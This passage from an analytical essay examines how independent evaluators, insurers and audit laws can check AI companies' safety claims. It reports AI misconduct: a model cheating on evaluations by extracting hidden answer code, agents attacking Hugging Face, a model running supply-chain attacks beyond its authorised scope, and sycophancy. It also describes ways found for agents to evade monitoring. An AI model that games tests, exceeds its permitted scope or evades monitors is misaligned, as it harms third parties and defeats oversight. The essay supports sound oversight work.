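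Shareholders also have little power over how Anthropic is run. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. An investor who distrusts a system card can sell the shares or sue but can't replace management. This makes investors a weaker check on false claims, but it also means the company's leaders can publish bad news or delay a model without fearing that shareholders will remove them.

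Even so, commercial pressure may affect what Anthropic does. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A short wait might also be a sensible way to start, and Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen it.

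Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to people who neither buy its products nor own its shares. In it, the company would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. But Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A fuller statement would have the same weakness unless someone outside the company could check it, and the people it described might have no right to sue if it misled them.

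## Evaluators allowed inside the companies

A company can let an outsider check its private tests by giving them access to the model and the records. Since 2025, AI companies have given such access to a competitor, a government institute and several nonprofit testing groups. In the honesty condition, this access raises q, the chance that outsiders catch an overstatement. But customers and investors can react only if the evaluator is free to tell them what it found.

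### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude invented the situations and played the users, and Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model was being tested. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when the tester's instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 was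 sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more things up.

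The result for GPT-4.1 was probably the most useful to outsiders, since OpenAI had released that model in April without a system card. The result did not show whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a danger threshold, because Anthropic did not measure how much the model's help would add to what an attacker could already do. Filters in OpenAI's products might also have blocked some of the requests.

Neither company saw the other's logs or unreleased models, so the exercise could not test claims about internal safeguards. The results also came too late to do OpenAI much harm, because it had already launched GPT-5 and could answer the criticism of sycophancy and misuse by saying that the new model had improved on both.

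A rival has the skill to find a model's faults and a commercial reason to publicise them. In a mutual exercise it also has a reason to be gentle, because the other company can retaliate. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was to avoid major misunderstandings, but it could also have given each company a chance to soften the other's report. Still, both published findings that helped their competitor. Anthropic conceded that OpenAI's o3 was often at least as good as its own best public models, and OpenAI welcomed this as "external validation" of its work on reasoning. VentureBeat presented the exercise as helpful to businesses choosing between models, so a bad result could in principle have reduced sales, though no one has measured whether it did.

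### What outside testers found in 2026

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its full release. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) therefore got three very different figures, depending on how it counted the cheating:

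| Attempts in which Sol cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" level. METR's conclusion is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

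METR was also reassured by OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments", which had caught Sol misbehaving. About two weeks later, agents, some of them running Sol, attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored every test. METR had only remote access to the model and what OpenAI told it, so it could not independently check what the monitors missed. In the same post, it had warned that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether models were learning to evade the monitors.

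The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to contradicting OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed that the model was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that in one test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI ran a different test, in which the models could attack simulated open-source software outside their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

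AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore a poor guide to what customers would experience. It still contradicts the general conclusion OpenAI drew from its own figures, though it doesn't refute the figures themselves, because Astra, the newer model, strayed more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's system card described outside tests in which Astra attempted these attacks, but Socket, a security company, points out that the launch announcement left those tests out.

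AISI has also supported one of OpenAI's less flattering claims, that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 1 December it announced that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats, including that there were no human defenders and that a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

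Evaluators can also examine a company's judgements. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument using non-public material and wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose size and questions made it weak evidence about risk. METR did not say that the risk was high, but readers who could not assess Anthropic's claim themselves now knew that a well-informed outsider found the case for it inadequate.

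### The first evaluators inside

In most of these tests, evaluators outside the company examined a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking the final version could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a company's staff, systems and non-public information, so they can examine the tests and monitors themselves.

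*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first pilot in March 2026. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

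METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, separate from their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all their user's permissions.

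Both pilots made a credence claim checkable, but only for a few people. OpenAI had told the public in December 2025 that it relied on monitoring, and the researchers could confirm that the monitoring existed and show how an agent could avoid it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which METR and Redwood published on 22 October. OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

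### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessments.

Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. The most detailed published terms are those of Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers:

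| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Employees may talk to the team as they would to colleagues, except on a few subjects | OpenAI approves the employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Grounds for withholding information | Customer data, legal advice, details of model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security risks, intellectual property |
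| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact some information | Apollo will publish reports and can explain the limits on its work |

The other three have narrower or vaguer arrangements at OpenAI. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help find faults during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than auditing.

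Critics argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but also thought they fell short of the promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved.

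On the published terms, the critics are right, because assessors who needed permission to speak to most staff did not have an employee's access. The critics could show this because Altman's promise was fairly specific and the assessors disclosed their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. Altman made his promise only two months before this first phase, so OpenAI could still keep it later.

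### Choices that decide what the public learns

Charnock and colleagues set out the decisions a company and its evaluators have to make before an evaluation starts. They recommend that evaluators have access to whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. If the company refuses a request, it should tell the evaluator why. They also recommend continuous assessments, because internal systems change so often that a one-off finding may soon be out of date.

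Under the proposal, the evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The company would then publish a follow-up saying which recommendations it will adopt and when. If it ignored a serious problem, the evaluator could go to the board and eventually to a government body. A follow-up report would be especially useful in a case like OpenAI's monitoring flaws, where the public has only the company's claim that it fixed them.

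Publication rights matter because a company veto can make the published reports misleading as a group, even if each one is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and find a serious flaw in four. If companies block two of those four, the public sees eight reports, and only two of them (25%) describe a serious flaw, although evaluators found one in 40% of their reviews.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of Sol, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Companies have given up more control in other cases. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026, they could approve which of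 their secrets it disclosed but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

Anthropic's October terms go further by letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But only evaluators in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers can do this, and METR is the only one in that tier. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

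An exit clause, an option that Charnock and colleagues mention, would undo much of this by letting a company withdraw from an evaluation before the findings came out. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company could use it to hide the worst results. If the company had to announce each evaluation at the start, readers would at least know that a report was missing.

### Four levels of assurance

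An evaluator's report can rest on a week of remote testing or on months inside the company, and most readers will not know how much difference that makes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would tell them how far to trust an audit:

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of advanced models.
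- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. It is not feasible yet either.

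METR's test of Sol fits AAL-1. METR's six-person team at Anthropic has some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but whether it reaches that level will depend on how much of the company it manages to examine. OpenAI's agreements seem to fall between the two levels, since assessors see internal systems but OpenAI controls much of what they see. No current arrangement would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors, for example by hiding a dangerous model.

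The proposal's many contributors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it. This is a reason to have someone else check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Who chooses the evaluator

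AI companies choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. OpenAI picked its four assessors and negotiated different terms with each, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) considers incompatible with independence. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, make companies use standard terms so they can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic says it requires evaluators at the leading edge to be financially and operationally independent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

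These measures deal with money better than with access. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on companies to invite it back, as METR did after the July attack. Anthropic also decides who enters its top tier, so an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be agreeable even if it is unpaid. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be difficult with so few qualified AI evaluators. A legal right of access for accredited evaluators would help more, because a company could not withdraw that access.

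### Credit for opening the door

A company can also gain trust just by announcing that it will let evaluators in. The day after Anthropic admitted METR, the security consultant John Strand called it "the best news I've seen all week" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs was more sceptical in the same article: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell noted that those banks get whole teams with decades of experience to draw on.

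The pilots partly answer Krell. One researcher found flaws at Anthropic in three weeks, and two did so at OpenAI, so even a small team can show that an assurance is too strong. Showing that an assurance is justified is much harder, because the worst problem may be in something the team had no time to examine. AI tools can help with the volume of material, but Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that the output of their analysis agents was often wrong or overconfident.

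A company deserves only modest credit for hosting evaluators, and more once it has published their criticisms and let them confirm that it fixed the problems.

### Leaks and lawsuits

Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor or expose those secrets to theft. During the OpenAI pilot, both researchers had escorts on site, and the company's devices never left the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, since the company doesn't have to send sensitive access credentials over the internet. They add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a rival might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately. American law already bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after supervising it.

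Testing on an outsider's own computers also risks letting AI agents act outside the test. In a routine test that AISI began on 25 July, AI agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Testing inside the companies might not have prevented this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to contain their own tests that summer.

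Legal exposure is harder to manage than leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could similarly end up in a lawsuit against an AI company. If evaluations stay voluntary, only companies that invite scrutiny take on this risk, much as honest disclosure can hurt a company more than silence. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear much of the risk, because an evaluation that could never reveal wrongdoing would give the public no assurance.

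### Insurers and compulsory audits

An insurer has a more direct reason to doubt a safety claim, because it may have to pay if the claim is wrong. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million of damage and believes the chance of a full payout is 1% a year, for an expected cost of $5 million a year. If the safeguards are weaker than the developer says and the true chance is 3%, the expected cost is $15 million, so the insurer could afford a thorough inspection. If the inspection found weak safeguards, the insurer could charge more or refuse cover. A developer with good safeguards would want the inspection too, since it would lower the premium.

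Insurers could evaluate AI companies from the inside, but for now this is mostly a possibility. Brundage and colleagues name insurers among those who need reliable ways to verify safeguards, but they also report that some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. They recommend that governments settle those requests quickly and require the AI companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Even then, an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay, which exclude the part of a disaster that exceeds the policy limit and harm for which no one could successfully sue. It may also keep its findings private. The public would then benefit from any improvement in safety but couldn't use the findings to judge the company's claims.

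Legislators can make outside checks compulsory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. From 2028, Senate Bill 315 in Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with their duties under the law, which include publishing a safety framework. A company will no longer be able to avoid the risks of an audit by declining one, so careful companies will be at less of a disadvantage.

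Under the Illinois duty, the company still hires its own auditor. The audit also checks compliance, which is narrower than checking whether the company's safety claims are true. An auditor could correctly certify that a developer had published everything the law requires without deciding whether its models deserve the rating "low".
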